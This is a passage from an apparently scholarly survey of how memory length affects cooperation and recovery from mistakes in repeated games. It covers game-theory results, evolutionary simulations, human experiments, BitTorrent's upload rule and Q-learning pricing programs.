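The all-or-none rule benefits from these results when its punishment exceeds the minimum needed to deter defection. Generous tit for tat and the mildest counting rules do not, because players who use them are indifferent, so their equilibria are not strict. Mailath and Morris note that other economists have used such indifference to prove folk theorems for the prisoner's dilemma with private signals. But they consider it arguably implausible that players would randomise differently after histories that leave them with the same payoffs.

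Finite memory can still limit cooperation when the shared signal is unreliable. Mailath and Olszewski describe a 2005 result by Harold Cole and Narayana Kocherlakota, who required both players to act alike after every history. Under that requirement, in some versions of the prisoner's dilemma with noisy public signals, players with finite memory could sustain only constant defection, while players with unlimited memory could do better. *How Robust is the Folk Theorem?* (Hörner and Olszewski, 2009) shows that this failure comes from a further restriction and not from finite memory alone.

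If the players may act differently, one of them can bear the punishment while the other gains from it, as under CAPRI. *How Robust is the Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Monitoring?* (Hörner and Olszewski, 2006) proves that strategies with finite memory can then achieve the payoffs available with unlimited memory, though with two players these payoffs must exceed those of some one-round equilibrium. The proof requires signals that can statistically distinguish one player's deviations from another's. The players divide the game into blocks and use moves at the end of each block to communicate who should do well in the next. More patient players need a longer memory in this construction, so a short record is not always enough for patient players.

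### Lending to people with a record

Unlike Alice, who has a continuing relationship with Bob, a lender who meets a borrower only once has no future with that borrower to consider when deciding whether to punish a default. Bhaskar and Thomas (2019), in *Community Enforcement of Trust with Bounded Memory*, study a large society in which people meet at random and records of past defaults disappear after a fixed time. To make borrowers repay, lenders should refuse to lend to anyone with a default on record until that record expires.

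Suppose that records last three rounds and show exactly when each default happened. A borrower in the last of those rounds will have a clean record in the next if he repays, so he has as much to lose from a new default as a borrower whose record is already clean. A lender can therefore profit by trusting him. If every lender reasons this way, exclusion lasts only two rounds, and a borrower in the second round is in the same position. Lenders will trust him too, and the same reasoning applies to a borrower in the first round, so default carries no penalty.

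Bhaskar and Thomas prove that trust then cannot survive in any purifiable equilibrium, meaning one that still holds when each person's payoffs include small random elements that nobody else sees. Keeping the records longer would not help, since the same reasoning works backwards from any expiry date.

A less detailed record can restore the punishment. If lenders see only that a borrower defaulted at some point in the last three rounds, they cannot tell recent defaulters from those whose records are about to clear. A borrower who defaulted in the previous round already faces two more rounds of exclusion after this one, so another default would add only one. For a borrower in his last round on record, a new default would add three, which makes him a much better risk. Since a lender might be dealing with either, he has reason to refuse both.

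## Recovery when mistakes keep happening

If each player makes a mistake in 1% of rounds, a pair goes about 50 rounds between mistakes on average. A new mistake can therefore happen while the previous one is still in the players' memory windows. The useful measure is then the share of rounds in which the players cooperate, which depends on how often retaliation starts and how long it lasts.

### All-or-none players under steady errors

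Two all-or-none players with the same k always intend the same move. If each makes an implementation error with probability ε, their moves match when neither errs or both do, which has the probability

q = (1 − ε)² + ε² = 1 − 2ε(1 − ε).

This is true whether they intend to cooperate or to defect, so each round matches or fails to match independently of the others. They intend to cooperate after k matches in a row, and the share of rounds in which they do so is

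q^k = [1 − 2ε(1 − ε)]^k.

Zhang, Wu and Wang derive the corresponding formula for groups of any size, in which a mistake by any member breaks the match. With ε = 1% and k = 10, two players intend to cooperate 82% of the time, but members of a group of ten intend to do so only 37% of the time.

The table gives the results for two players. Recovery time here is the time from a mistake to the next round in which both players intend to cooperate.

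| k | Intended cooperation, ε = 0.1% | ε = 1% | ε = 5% | Average recovery time, ε = 1% | Lowest b/c at which the rule is stable, ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 98% | 91% | 2.0 | 2.04 |
| 5 | 99% | 90% | 61% | 6.3 | 1.22 |
| 10 | 98% | 82% | 37% | 12.2 | 1.11 |
| 40 | 92% | 45% | 2% | 62.9 | 1.04 |

Without further errors, a pair with k = 40 would recover in round 41. At ε = 1%, recovery takes 63 rounds on average, because a new mistake during the punishment, even an accidental cooperation, creates a mismatch that restarts the count. Cooperation lasts about 50 rounds before a mistake ends it, regardless of window length, so this pair spends more time punishing than cooperating.

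Errors also weaken the deterrent. A deliberate defection adds less punishment if a mistake would soon have set one off anyway. Without discounting, the rule is stable if

c ≤ (1 − 2ε)² (b − c)(1 + q + … + q^(k−1)).

At ε = 1%, no window length sustains cooperation when b/c is below 1.02. Lengthening the window from 10 to 40 rounds lowers the required b/c by only 0.07 and cuts intended cooperation almost in half.

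The tally rule that Zhang, Lin and colleagues proposed does better because a mismatch during recovery subtracts one point instead of restarting the count. At ε = 1%, the improvement is small for k = 10, from 82% to 83%. For k = 40 it is larger, from 45% to 55%, because more mistakes interrupt a long recovery.

Under the proportional counting rule, by contrast, the window makes no difference. If both players defect in a share d of rounds, that is also the average share of defections in their windows, so each intends to defect with average probability gd. Adding the errors gives

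d = ε + (1 − 2ε)gd, or d = ε/(1 − g(1 − 2ε)).

With g = 1/3 and ε = 1%, the players cooperate in 98.5% of rounds for every k.

### Misread moves

After an implementation error, both players know which move Bob made. If Alice instead misreads Bob's cooperation as a defection, their records differ. Yi and colleagues point out that this lasts for only k rounds, until the misread move drops out of the window. But players whose records agree again may still be quarrelling. These are the moves of two CAPRI players after Alice misreads Bob's move in round 0:

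| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | C | C | D | C | D | D |
| Alice | C | D | C | D | D | D |

Alice punishes the imagined defection once, in round 1. Bob sees an unprovoked defection and punishes it once, in round 2. Alice thought the matter was settled, so she counts this as a second offence, and her rule now requires her to defect. From round 4 on, both players' windows contain the same moves, and both defect until one cooperates by accident, which can take a long time.

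TFT-ATFT players start taking turns defecting, as under tit for tat, until another mistake ends the cycle. Yi and colleagues conclude that their rule is robust to misreadings as long as these are much rarer than implementation errors.

All-or-none players recover more reliably. Alice defects in round 1 while Bob cooperates, and both see that their moves differed. They both defect for the next k rounds and cooperate again in round k + 2, only one round later than after a real defection.

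### Waiting for evidence

A longer record can also prevent quarrels, if Alice uses it to decide whether Bob's defections are more than bad luck. Suppose that 5% of moves go wrong, and compare three conditions for retaliating:

| Chance that Alice's condition is met in a given round | One defection | Two in a row | Three in the last ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob always intends to cooperate (false alarm) | 5% | 0.25% | 1.2% |
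| Bob defects at random in half of all rounds | 50% | 25% | 95% |
| Bob intends to defect in every other round | 50% | 5% | 99.9% |

Retaliating only after two defections in a row, as in tit for two tats, almost eliminates false alarms but misses a partner who spaces out his defections. Retaliating only after three defections within ten rounds catches him and produces a quarter as many false alarms as retaliating after every defection. He can still defect deliberately about twice in every ten rounds without triggering retaliation, provided he doesn't also defect by mistake.

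The ten-round condition delays retaliation, but it can also keep Alice retaliating long after the mistakes that triggered it. If she retaliates for as long as her window contains three defections, a false alarm can last up to eight rounds. If Bob follows the same rule, three rounds of her retaliation are enough to make him retaliate too, and then neither stops. When mistakes are rare, about 58% of false alarms lead to this.

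In *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting*, Radner (1985) avoided this by setting the length of the punishment separately. He considered an employer who sees whether each period's work succeeds but not how hard the worker tries. The employer pays a fixed wage for R periods, then compares the number of successes with a quota, which is the number an honest worker could expect minus a margin for bad luck. If the worker meets the quota, a new review begins with a clean record. If not, both sides act for M periods as they would in a one-off deal, and then a new review begins.

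Suppose Alice reviews Bob in this way when 5% of moves go wrong:

| Rounds reviewed | Mistakes expected | Defections allowed | Chance that an honest partner fails | Room for deliberate defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 3 | 1.6% | 10% of rounds |
| 100 | 5 | 10 | 1.1% | 5% of rounds |
| 400 | 20 | 30 | 1.1% | 2.5% of rounds |

In Radner's construction, the margin grows faster than the square root of R but more slowly than R, so a longer review reduces both the chance that Alice punishes Bob unfairly and his room to cheat per round towards zero. The penalty grows in proportion to R, but it becomes rare enough that sufficiently patient players get as close as they like to full efficiency.

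The players have to be very patient. If Bob defects at the start of a 100-round review, any penalty is 100 rounds away, and with δ = 0.95 it has only 0.6% of the weight of an immediate one. Radner notes that a worker who has met the quota has no reason to keep trying until the review ends, and neither does one who is too far behind to meet it. He suggests giving the worker a share of any extra successes and making the penalty longer for a larger shortfall.

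Reviews are less effective when partners see only a joint result and not each other's contributions. *Repeated Partnership Games with Imperfect Monitoring and No Discounting* (Radner, 1986) showed that such partners can still sustain efficient cooperation if they do not discount the future. But *An Example of a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting* (Radner, Myerson and Maskin, 1986) describes a case in which any discounting, however slight, keeps every equilibrium at least a fixed distance from full efficiency.

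### Keeping a running balance

Alice can also tolerate mistakes without ever clearing the record. Under cumulative reciprocity, which Li, Zhao and colleagues (2022) studied in *Evolution of cooperation through cumulative reciprocity*, she subtracts her defections from Bob's over the whole game. She cooperates as long as the difference is no greater than her tolerance, Δ.

If Δ is at least 1 and the players start even, the other player does not retaliate against a single defection. With Δ = 0, Alice defects once, which makes the balance even again, so Bob accepts it and they recover in round 2, as CAPRI players do.

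When errors keep happening, the balance drifts between −Δ and Δ. If they are rare, it is equally likely to be at any of the 2Δ + 1 integers in that range. Alice defects in response to Bob's mistake only if the balance is already at Δ, and her single defection returns it to Δ. Each mistake therefore leads to 1/(2Δ + 1) further defections on average, which is one third for Δ = 1 and one seventh for Δ = 3. At ε = 1%, Li and colleagues' exact formula gives cooperation rates of 98.7% for Δ = 1 and 98.9% for Δ = 3. The highest possible rate is 99%, because even players who always intend to cooperate sometimes defect by mistake.

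The unlimited record protects Alice from the repeated exploitation that tit for two tats allows. Errors aside, Bob can get at most Δ + 1 defections ahead of her over the whole game. He cannot restore her patience by cooperating for a hundred rounds, because the balance does not change when both cooperate.

Li and colleagues prove that both players earn the same long-run average payoff, whatever strategy the opponent uses. Neither player can gain by abandoning the rule unless errors occur, in which case a player does slightly better by cooperating unconditionally. This advantage disappears as errors become rare.

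Misread moves are a more serious problem because they never drop out of the tally. Each time a player misreads cooperation as defection, the range of balances at which both players will cooperate narrows by one. With Δ = 1, that range contains three values, so three such misreadings eliminate it. The players then take turns defecting, and a fourth misreading leads to mutual defection. Misreading a defection as cooperation widens the range, but this seldom happens between cooperative players because they rarely defect. A higher tolerance only postpones the breakdown. If misreadings are rare and there are no other errors, the pair cooperates in about half the rounds in the long run, whatever the value of Δ.

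Li and colleagues also compared the rule with the behaviour of 43 pairs of people, whose moves went wrong 10% of the time. Of the eight rules tested, only cumulative reciprocity predicted all 20 moves of a substantial share of participants. But the experiment may have favoured this rule, because participants saw in every round how often each player had cooperated so far.

### Simpler rules at high error rates

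So far, remembering both players' moves has helped players recover from mistakes, because a player can take her own defections into account. In *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions*, Sun, Su and Wang (2025) found that this advantage can disappear when errors are frequent. They compared the family of memory-k rules, which use both players' last k moves, with the family of reactive-k rules, which use only the partner's.

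In their model, people play repeated games with their neighbours on a network and tend to copy neighbours who do well. The researchers calculated how high b/c must be for cooperation to exceed 50% in the long run. Each network has a threshold τ for games of a single round. When the games repeat, the threshold becomes

(Lτ + 1)/(τ + L),

where L is an indicator that depends on the family of rules, the error rate and the expected length of the game, but not on the network. On a network with τ = 10, a family with L = 5 lowers the threshold to 3.4, and one with L = 2.2 lowers it to 1.9. Among values above 1, a smaller L therefore means that repetition helps cooperation more. An infinite L means that repetition has no effect, and a negative L means that it does harm.

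These were the results for rules with k = 1 and no randomness in endlessly repeated games:

| | No errors | Low error rate | High error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive rules | L = 5 | L infinite | L infinite |
| Memory-1 rules | L = 2.2 | L positive | L negative |

Reactive rules do better at high error rates here only because they do no harm. Among rules that randomise, L rises with the error rate for both families, and reactive rules again do better once errors are frequent. Sun and colleagues report the same pattern for longer windows. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (Baek, Jeong and colleagues, 2016) reports that remembering one's own last move typically helps cooperation, which agrees with Sun and colleagues' results at low error rates.

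Even a tiny error rate makes L infinite for reactive rules. There are only four such rules: always cooperate, always defect, tit for tat, and its opposite, which cooperates only after a defection. With any errors, a pair using tit for tat cooperates half the time in the long run, and so does a pair using its opposite. Cooperation can therefore become more common only if unconditional cooperators gain on unconditional defectors. Tit for tat rewards the cooperators, but its opposite rewards the defectors by exactly as much, so the two effects cancel.

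This cancellation depends on weak selection, the assumption that payoffs influence copying so little that all the rules stay almost equally common. A rule that rewards defection then counts as much as tit for tat, although few people would choose it. L therefore measures the average effect of a family, and a particular rule can do much better. For instance, players using win-stay lose-shift, a memory-1 rule, still intend to cooperate in 91% of rounds at a 5% error rate.

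A plausible reason the memory-1 rules decline is that they respond to two moves, either of which may be a mistake. At a 20% error rate, the partner's last move is wrong 20% of the time, but at least one of the two players' last moves is wrong 36% of the time. These errors also make a player's own last move a less reliable guide to who defected first.

### Delaying retaliation and prolonging it

A player can use extra rounds of memory to put off retaliation or to extend it, and under steady errors the two have opposite effects. Zhang, Wu and Wang's tolerant version of the all-or-none rule allows a direct comparison, because k sets the length of punishment and t sets how many further matching rounds a player needs before she overlooks a mismatch. From their formula, two such players intend to cooperate in the following shares of rounds:

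| k | Overlooks a mismatch | ε = 1% | ε = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never | 98% | 91% |
| 1 | After ten more matching rounds | 99.6% | 94% |
| 10 | Never | 82% | 37% |
| 10 | After ten more matching rounds | 96% | 48% |

With win-stay lose-shift (top row), cooperation is 91% at a 5% error rate. A player who uses a longer record of past rounds to overlook isolated mistakes raises it to 94%. If she instead uses the record to extend punishment to ten rounds, cooperation falls to 37%.

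If Alice overlooks mistakes, a partner who knows that t = 10 can defect once every eleven rounds without being punished, and she loses b each time. A player who expects mostly mistakes can accept that risk, but one who expects deliberate defections needs a running balance or a review to limit them.

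## Memory length in evolving populations and in human players

The calculations so far take the players' rules as given. Researchers use evolutionary simulations to find out which rules would spread if players copied those who earn more, and experiments to find out which rules people follow.

### How the simulations work

Glynatsi and colleagues simulated 100 players of the donation game with b = 1 and c = 0.5. All players defect at first. At each step, one player switches to a mutant rule with cooperation probabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1. Players tend to copy others who earn more, so the mutant rule either spreads to the whole population or dies out before the next one appears.

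If d₁ is the mutants' payoff advantage per round when there is one of them, d₂ their advantage when there are two, and so on, the chance that the mutant rule takes over is

1 / (1 + e^(−βd₁) + e^(−β(d₁+d₂)) + … + e^(−β(d₁+…+d₉₉))).

The parameter β sets how strongly payoffs influence copying, and here β = 1. A mutant that earns the same as everyone else has a 1% chance of taking over the population. That chance is 9.5% if the mutant always earns 0.1 more, and about 1 in 200,000 if it always earns 0.1 less. Most advantageous mutants therefore die out by chance, so a simulation needs many mutants. Glynatsi and colleagues used 10 million for k = 1 and k = 2, and 20 million for k = 3. At each step they recorded how often the prevailing rule cooperates with a copy of itself.

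This gives average cooperation, not recovery time. A rate of 90% could mean that players defect for a single round now and then, or cooperate for 90 rounds and then defect for ten. The other evolutionary studies below also report only average cooperation or payoffs.

Recovery still affects which rules spread. Baek and colleagues simulated players who see only the partner's last move and sometimes make mistakes. Tit for tat can invade a population of defectors, with a 1.3% chance of taking over. Unconditional cooperators then replace tit for tat because they avoid the long runs of retaliation that follow a mistake, and defectors replace the cooperators. Over many cycles, the population defects 62% of the time. When players also see their own last move and give up little by cooperating, the most common rule is win-stay lose-shift, which recovers from a mistake in two rounds.

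These simulations assume that players compare expected payoffs, as if they remembered the results of every game. *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* (2023) reports less cooperation when players remember fewer of their payoffs, so the simulated cooperation rates are probably too high for real populations.

### When everyone has the same window

Glynatsi and colleagues found that cooperation rises as the window grows from one round to three. The increase is largest for pattern rules and much smaller for counting rules. The small increase for counting rules fits the earlier result that, under the proportional counting rule, window length changes neither total retaliation nor the cooperation rate under steady errors.

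Cooperation was high only when partner strategies were common. A longer window increases the share of possible rules that are partner strategies, relative to the share that sustain mutual defection, so random mutation is more likely to produce a rule close to a partner strategy. Some of the benefit of longer memory may therefore come from how the simulation draws new rules. The benefit does not come from milder retaliation, because the minimum reply strength is c/b for every k.

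The rules that evolved for k = 2 also retaliated sooner than they had to. Under the exact partner conditions, it makes no difference whether a player retaliates in the round after a defection or one round later. But a randomly drawn rule never cooperates with certainty after mutual cooperation. It might cooperate 99% of the time, for example. Among these imperfect partner strategies, the ones that punish immediately withstand more mutants.

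Prompt punishment also shortens quarrels. With b/c = 2, as in these simulations, the mildest effective reply has a strength of 0.5. At that strength, a retaliatory defection comes on average two rounds after the original one if both players reply at once, and four rounds after it if both wait a round before replying. Expected total retaliation is 1 in both cases.

In Sun and colleagues' network model, when the game never ends, a longer memory window lowers the benefit-to-cost ratio that cooperation requires. When each round is likely to be the last, shorter windows do better because the game is usually over before a longer record becomes useful. Players who see only their partner's moves do better than players who see both sides' moves in short games, but worse in long ones.

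A simple record can be enough. In evolutionary simulations by Zhang and colleagues, a rule based on their tally of matching rounds, a single running number, outperformed rules that use the exact moves of the last one or two rounds.

### When players have different windows

A population may cooperate more if everyone has a long memory, but a player with a long memory won't necessarily do better than one with a short memory. Schmid and colleagues let players with different memories compete. Some could use both players' last moves, some only the partner's last move, and some no past moves. In each pair, the players repeatedly tried randomly drawn rules that fit their own memory type and tended to switch when a new rule would earn more.

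These are the average payoffs per round for b = 1 and c = 0.6, when payoffs have only a moderate influence on switching:

| What the player remembers | Against a player who remembers both moves | Against one who remembers the partner's move | Against one who remembers nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players' last moves | 0.154 | 0.106 | 0.047 |
| The partner's last move | 0.184 | 0.140 | 0.099 |
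| Nothing | 0.187 | 0.121 | 0.066 |

If everyone remembers both their own move and their partner's, each player earns 0.154. A newcomer who remembers only the partner's move earns 0.184, so such players multiply until they make up the whole population, and each then earns only 0.140. Schmid and colleagues call this a memory dilemma. They found a similar pattern when players with two rounds of memory competed against players with one. When cooperating lowers a player's own payoff only slightly and payoffs strongly influence how players switch strategies, the players with more memory win instead.

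The disadvantage comes from searching a larger set of rules. Suppose a player does best by almost always defecting. The chance that a random rule has every cooperation probability below 0.1 is 10% if the rule has one probability, 1% if it has two and 0.01% if it has four. Players with simpler rules therefore find extreme behaviour sooner, which helps them where cooperation is hard to sustain.

Schmid and colleagues tested this explanation by drawing four random numbers for every player. Players who remembered both moves used all four, and the others used averages of them, which made extreme rules equally hard for everyone to find. The memory dilemma disappeared, but it returned when the players with less memory used the most extreme of the four numbers instead of averages.

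The two sets of simulations therefore agree more than they seem to, because in both, players with more memory usually cooperate best with each other. Whether longer memory can spread depends on how players find new rules, and people do not pick their rules at random.

### Students shown zero to four past rounds

Experimenters cannot easily vary how much people remember, but they can control what people know about each partner. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments*, recruited 368 students in Beijing and divided them into groups of eight. In each of 150 rounds, every student played the prisoner's dilemma once with a randomly chosen member of the group. The screen showed both players' moves from their last k meetings, with k between 0 and 4. Partners were anonymous, so this record was all a student knew about her partner. The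 payoffs were equivalent to those of a donation game with b/c = 2.

Cooperation started at about 50% and at first fell in every condition. It kept falling to about 10% with no record, but with a record of any length it recovered and eventually passed 50%. Over the last 70 rounds, cooperation was highest with a two-round window (k = 2), at about 60%. This was significantly higher than for k = 0 and k = 4, but not for k = 1 or k = 3, so the best window could be one, two or three rounds.

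Ma and colleagues explain the peak by two opposing effects. The first is that longer records make cooperation steadier. Students sometimes defected even when their record showed only mutual cooperation, but they did so less often when the record was longer. A longer clean record is better evidence that a partner is reliable, and it gives the student more to lose. In the model, the chance of such a defection is σ^k, with σ fitted at 0.30, so it falls from 30% for k = 1 to 9%, 3% and 1% for k = 2, 3 and 4.

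The second effect is that longer memory makes players less forgiving. Remembered defections influenced the students more than remembered cooperation did. In the model, when half of the remembered rounds are defections, a player is therefore less likely to cooperate if it remembers more rounds. Extending memory from one round to two makes cooperation much steadier, but extending it further adds little steadiness, and the second effect becomes the larger one.

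When the record showed only defection, the students switched back to cooperation significantly more often for k = 1 than for the longer windows, which fits this account. The model cannot reproduce this difference, because it multiplies a player's chance of cooperating by a power of the partner's share of cooperative moves. After a record of only defection, that chance is therefore zero for every k.

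The students' most common rule suggests a simpler explanation. Between 70% and 80% of them mostly cooperated with partners who had cooperated in more than half of the remembered meetings, and defected against those who had cooperated in fewer than half. For k = 1, this rule is tit for tat. For k = 3, a player overlooks a single defection, but after a run of defections her partner must cooperate twice before she cooperates again. A longer memory therefore protects cooperation from a single defection but makes a first attempt at reconciliation less likely to succeed.

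The windows are also hard to compare directly, because a record of full defection covers one bad meeting when k = 1, perhaps after many good ones, but four in a row when k = 4. Pairs with four bad meetings in a row are probably more hostile to begin with, and might have been slow to reconcile however many meetings the screen showed.

The experiment provides little evidence about recovery from a single defection for other reasons too. Ma and colleagues did not impose any mistakes, so nobody can tell which defections were accidents. Each pair met only about 21 times, usually with several rounds against other people in between. Most pairs settled into steady cooperation or steady defection, so the 60% average largely reflects how many pairs did each.

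Ma and colleagues suggest that the benefits of cooperation may have kept human working memory small. This goes well beyond their evidence, because they changed what people saw, not how much people could remember. Schmid and colleagues cite experiments in which players had to memorise other material during a repeated prisoner's dilemma. These players used simpler strategies and did worse than players with more memory free.

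### Leniency and forgiveness when moves go wrong

Fudenberg and colleagues came closer to measuring how people respond to a single defection. Their 384 participants played repeated games with a 7/8 chance of another round after each one, so games averaged about eight rounds. In most sessions, the computer reversed each player's move with probability 1/8. Players learned when it had reversed their own move, but not whether it had reversed their partner's.

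Leniency is how often a player cooperated in the round after the other player defected, counting only cases in which both had cooperated until that defection. Forgiveness is how often a player who had begun to retaliate returned to cooperation in the following round.

| b/c | Error rate | Cooperation in all rounds | Leniency | Forgiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1/8 | 32% | 29% | 15% |
| 2 | 1/8 | 49% | 63% | 18% |
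| 2.5 | 1/8 | 61% | 67% | 33% |
| 4 | 1/8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |
| 4 | 1/16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 4 | 0 | 78% | 42% | 19% |

(For leniency in the first row, their text gives 17% instead of 29%.)

When mistakes were possible and cooperation was worthwhile, about two thirds of players did not retaliate after a first defection, but retaliation was harder to end once it had begun. If every player forgave at the average rate, retaliation would last about three rounds for b/c = 4 and an error rate of 1/8, two rounds at the lower error rate and five with no errors. But some players forgave at once, and others never did.

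Leniency more than doubles between b/c = 1.5 and b/c = 2, while forgiveness hardly changes until b/c reaches 2.5. The strategies that Fudenberg and colleagues estimated from players' moves explain this difference. At b/c = 2, an estimated 46% of players used their longer memory only to delay retaliation, waiting for two or three consecutive rounds with a defection and then defecting forever. At b/c = 4, only 16% did this, and 41% used rules that are both lenient and forgiving, such as tit for two tats.

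The estimates cannot distinguish long retaliation from permanent retaliation, because the games were short and the list of strategies included nothing between two rounds of punishment and permanent punishment. Some players counted as unforgiving might have relented in a longer game.

For b/c = 4 and an error rate of 1/8, tit for two tats would have earned an average of 29.7 points per game against the strategies people used, compared with 21.0 for constant defection. Almost nobody exploited tit for two tats by defecting in every other round. The best exploitative strategy that Fudenberg and colleagues tested would have earned only 0.2% more than tit for two tats. Even so, 23% of players always defected, and many of them hardly ever tried cooperating, so they had little chance to discover that it earned more.

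In a later experiment, Rand and Fudenberg let players in a noisy game see what their partner had intended to do. Most players then responded only to intentions and used rules with less memory, and cooperation rose to about the level of games without errors. This suggests that people look further back when they need to work out whether a defection was deliberate.

In 2016, Camerer and colleagues repeated the experiment by Fudenberg and colleagues as part of a larger test of economics experiments and found a significant effect in the same direction.

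### Do people remember more than one round?

Breitmoser (2013), in *Cooperation, but no reciprocity*, disputed that people use these longer rules. He reanalysed about 37,000 decisions by 748 people in four experiments and found that a rule with one round of memory described them well. Under this rule, which he calls semi-grim, players cooperated on average about 90% of the time after mutual cooperation, 10% after mutual defection and 30% after a round in which only one player had defected. In that last case it made almost no difference who had defected, so the victim was about as likely to retaliate as the offender was to defect again.

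On his account, players choose partly at random after a one-sided defection. By chance, some will then cooperate and look lenient, while others will defect twice and look harsh. A researcher who considers only deterministic rules would mistake these random differences for several strategies with longer memories.

Breitmoser's averages imply that recovery can be very slow even with one round of memory, though he does not calculate recovery times himself. If both players follow these averages, they have only a 16% chance of returning to mutual cooperation before they fall into mutual defection. On average it takes 31 rounds until both cooperate again, much longer than most of these games lasted.

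His reanalysis included only the error-free games from Fudenberg and colleagues' experiment, whereas their evidence for longer memory comes mainly from the games with errors. In those games, a partner's move two rounds earlier clearly affected what players did, even after allowing for differences between people. Without errors, the effect was not significant. Fudenberg and colleagues also added rules with randomness to their list and still attributed most of the leniency to longer memory.

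Heller and Tubul (2023), in *Strategies in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, returned to the question with 145,800 choices by 1,734 players in error-free games. They described each player by how often he or she cooperated in the first round and after each of the four possible results of a round, and then used a computer to group similar players. They found five groups:

| Group | Share of players | Usual response to a partner's defection |
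|---|---|---|
| Almost always defect | 30% | Defect, as after anything else |
| Similar to tit for tat | 25% | Defect until the partner cooperates |
| Similar to tit for tat, but defect first | 20% | Defect until the partner cooperates |
| Similar to grim | 20% | Defect and rarely return |
| Almost always cooperate | 5% | Usually cooperate |

This model fits the data better than semi-grim play. Its improvement over random guessing is 85% of the most that any model with one round of memory could achieve. But that benchmark excludes models with longer memory, so the score cannot show that one round is enough.

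Better evidence comes from experiments in which people had to write down their strategies. In one that Heller and Tubul cite, 91% of participants chose rules with one round of memory, even though they could choose longer-memory versions of grim and tit for tat. In another, which set practically no limit on memory, 72% chose something very close to one of four common one-round rules. Heller and Tubul found that moves from two rounds back had a systematic but small effect.

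They left out games with errors, so their results do not contradict Fudenberg and colleagues'. People seem to rely mostly on the last round when every defection is deliberate, and to look further back when a defection may have been a mistake.

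## File-sharing software, pricing algorithms and reinforcement learners

A person's memory is hard to measure, but a programmer can set exactly how much of the past a program uses. Some programs follow reciprocal rules that a programmer wrote, and others learn their rules by trial and error.

### BitTorrent's twenty-second memory

In BitTorrent, a file-sharing system, people downloading the same file send pieces of it to each other. Each person's program, called a peer, cooperates by uploading. As Cohen (2003) explains in *Incentives Build Robustness in BitTorrent*, a peer uploads to only four others at a time by default. Every ten seconds it ranks them by how fast they have been sending it data, using a rolling average over about 20 seconds, and favours the fastest. Earlier versions used long-term totals, which worked badly because the value of a connection changes quickly.

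Suppose Alice's and Bob's programs are exchanging data and Bob's connection fails for half a minute. Alice's average download rate from Bob falls to zero, so her program stops uploading to him, and his program then stops uploading to her. Soon the failure is too old to fall within either program's averaging window. A rule that counts recent defections would then restore cooperation, but in BitTorrent an empty record gives Bob no advantage over other peers.

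Each peer therefore uploads to one other peer regardless of rank, and picks a new one every 30 seconds. When Alice picks Bob, her uploads raise her rank in his program. If she ranks high enough, he uploads to her, and the data he sends may raise his own rank enough for her to keep uploading to him after his turn ends. Cohen chose 30 seconds because transfers in both directions need time to reach full speed. Bob's wait depends on how many peers are taking turns; with 20, each gets a turn every ten minutes. When peers that used to supply Alice have sent nothing for over a minute, her program uploads to extra peers regardless of rank, and Cohen reports that downloads then recover much faster.

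*BitTorrent is an Auction* disputes the usual description of BitTorrent as tit for tat. A user can lose their place among the peers another user uploads to without slowing down, because others send faster. *Do Incentives Build Robustness in BitTorrent?*, by Piatek, Isdal and colleagues, describes a program that chooses its uploads strategically and achieved a median performance gain of 70% on a 1-megabit connection. They also found that average performance can fall if everyone uses the program.

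### One forced price cut

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) reports the closest machine counterpart to the one-off defection test. The researchers trained pairs of programs to set prices for two competing firms. Keeping the price high corresponds to cooperation, and undercutting the rival to defection.

The programs used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of estimates. For every state s (here, the prices the program remembers) and every action a (the price it could charge next), the table holds an estimate Q(s, a) of the discounted profit to come. After charging a, earning a profit π and arriving in a new state s′, the program updates one entry:

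new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [π + δ · max Q(s′, a′)].

The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and the maximum is over all the prices a′ the program could charge next. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries a random one. These random trials become rarer as training continues.

Each program chose among 15 prices and remembered both firms' prices from the last period (k = 1). This gives 15² = 225 states and 3,375 estimates. Training ended when neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods, which took between 400,000 and several million periods. In the main experiment, the programs ended up with 85% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would earn over competing firms. With no memory (k = 0), neither program could respond to a price cut, and they got 18%, much of it because the list of prices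 was coarse.

Calvano and colleagues then forced one program to undercut its rival for a single period and afterwards let both follow their learned rules. If both had been charging 1.78, the rival cut its price to about 1.54 in the next period. The defecting program also kept its price low, although its rival's previous price had been high. Prices then recovered gradually, after an average of 5.7 periods according to the online appendix. The forced cut was unprofitable in about 94% of sessions.

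Recovery can take almost six periods even with a memory of one because there are 225 possible states. With two players, two moves, k = 1 and no randomness, cooperation must return by round 3 or not at all, because only three kinds of round other than mutual cooperation exist. With 225 states, the return could in principle take 224 periods. The current prices can show how far the recovery has progressed, as the finely graded contributions do in Barlo and colleagues' theory.

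*Learning to Charge More* (2025) gives conditions under which Q-learners do this. After a deviation, both firms drop to the competitive price and then climb through a fixed series of prices to the collusive one. With j prices in between, they return to the collusive price in round j + 2, so if j is zero they recover in round 2, like a pair using win-stay lose-shift. The Q-learning program in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) also learned to punish for a single period and then return.

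Calvano and colleagues never found their pricing programs using grim trigger. They explain that a random price experiment would eventually have set it off and trapped both programs in low prices, so only rules that restart cooperation could keep prices high during training.

Recovery also slowed when more firms competed, to 11.7 periods with three and 18.4 with four, although k was still 1. Part of the slowdown may come from incomplete learning. When Calvano and colleagues gave three firms many more random trials and a lower learning rate, the average recovery time fell from 11.7 periods to 7.5.

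### Whether the price war is a deterrent

Calvano and colleagues interpret the price war as punishment that keeps both firms from undercutting. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* reproduced the price path in 1,024 newly trained pairs of programs but disputes this interpretation. Prices returned in 98% of pairs, after 4.7 periods on average. However, when the researchers forced one program to raise its price, the rival usually still cut its own, and prices returned in the same way. In 89% of pairs, the learned rules led back to the same prices from all 225 states.

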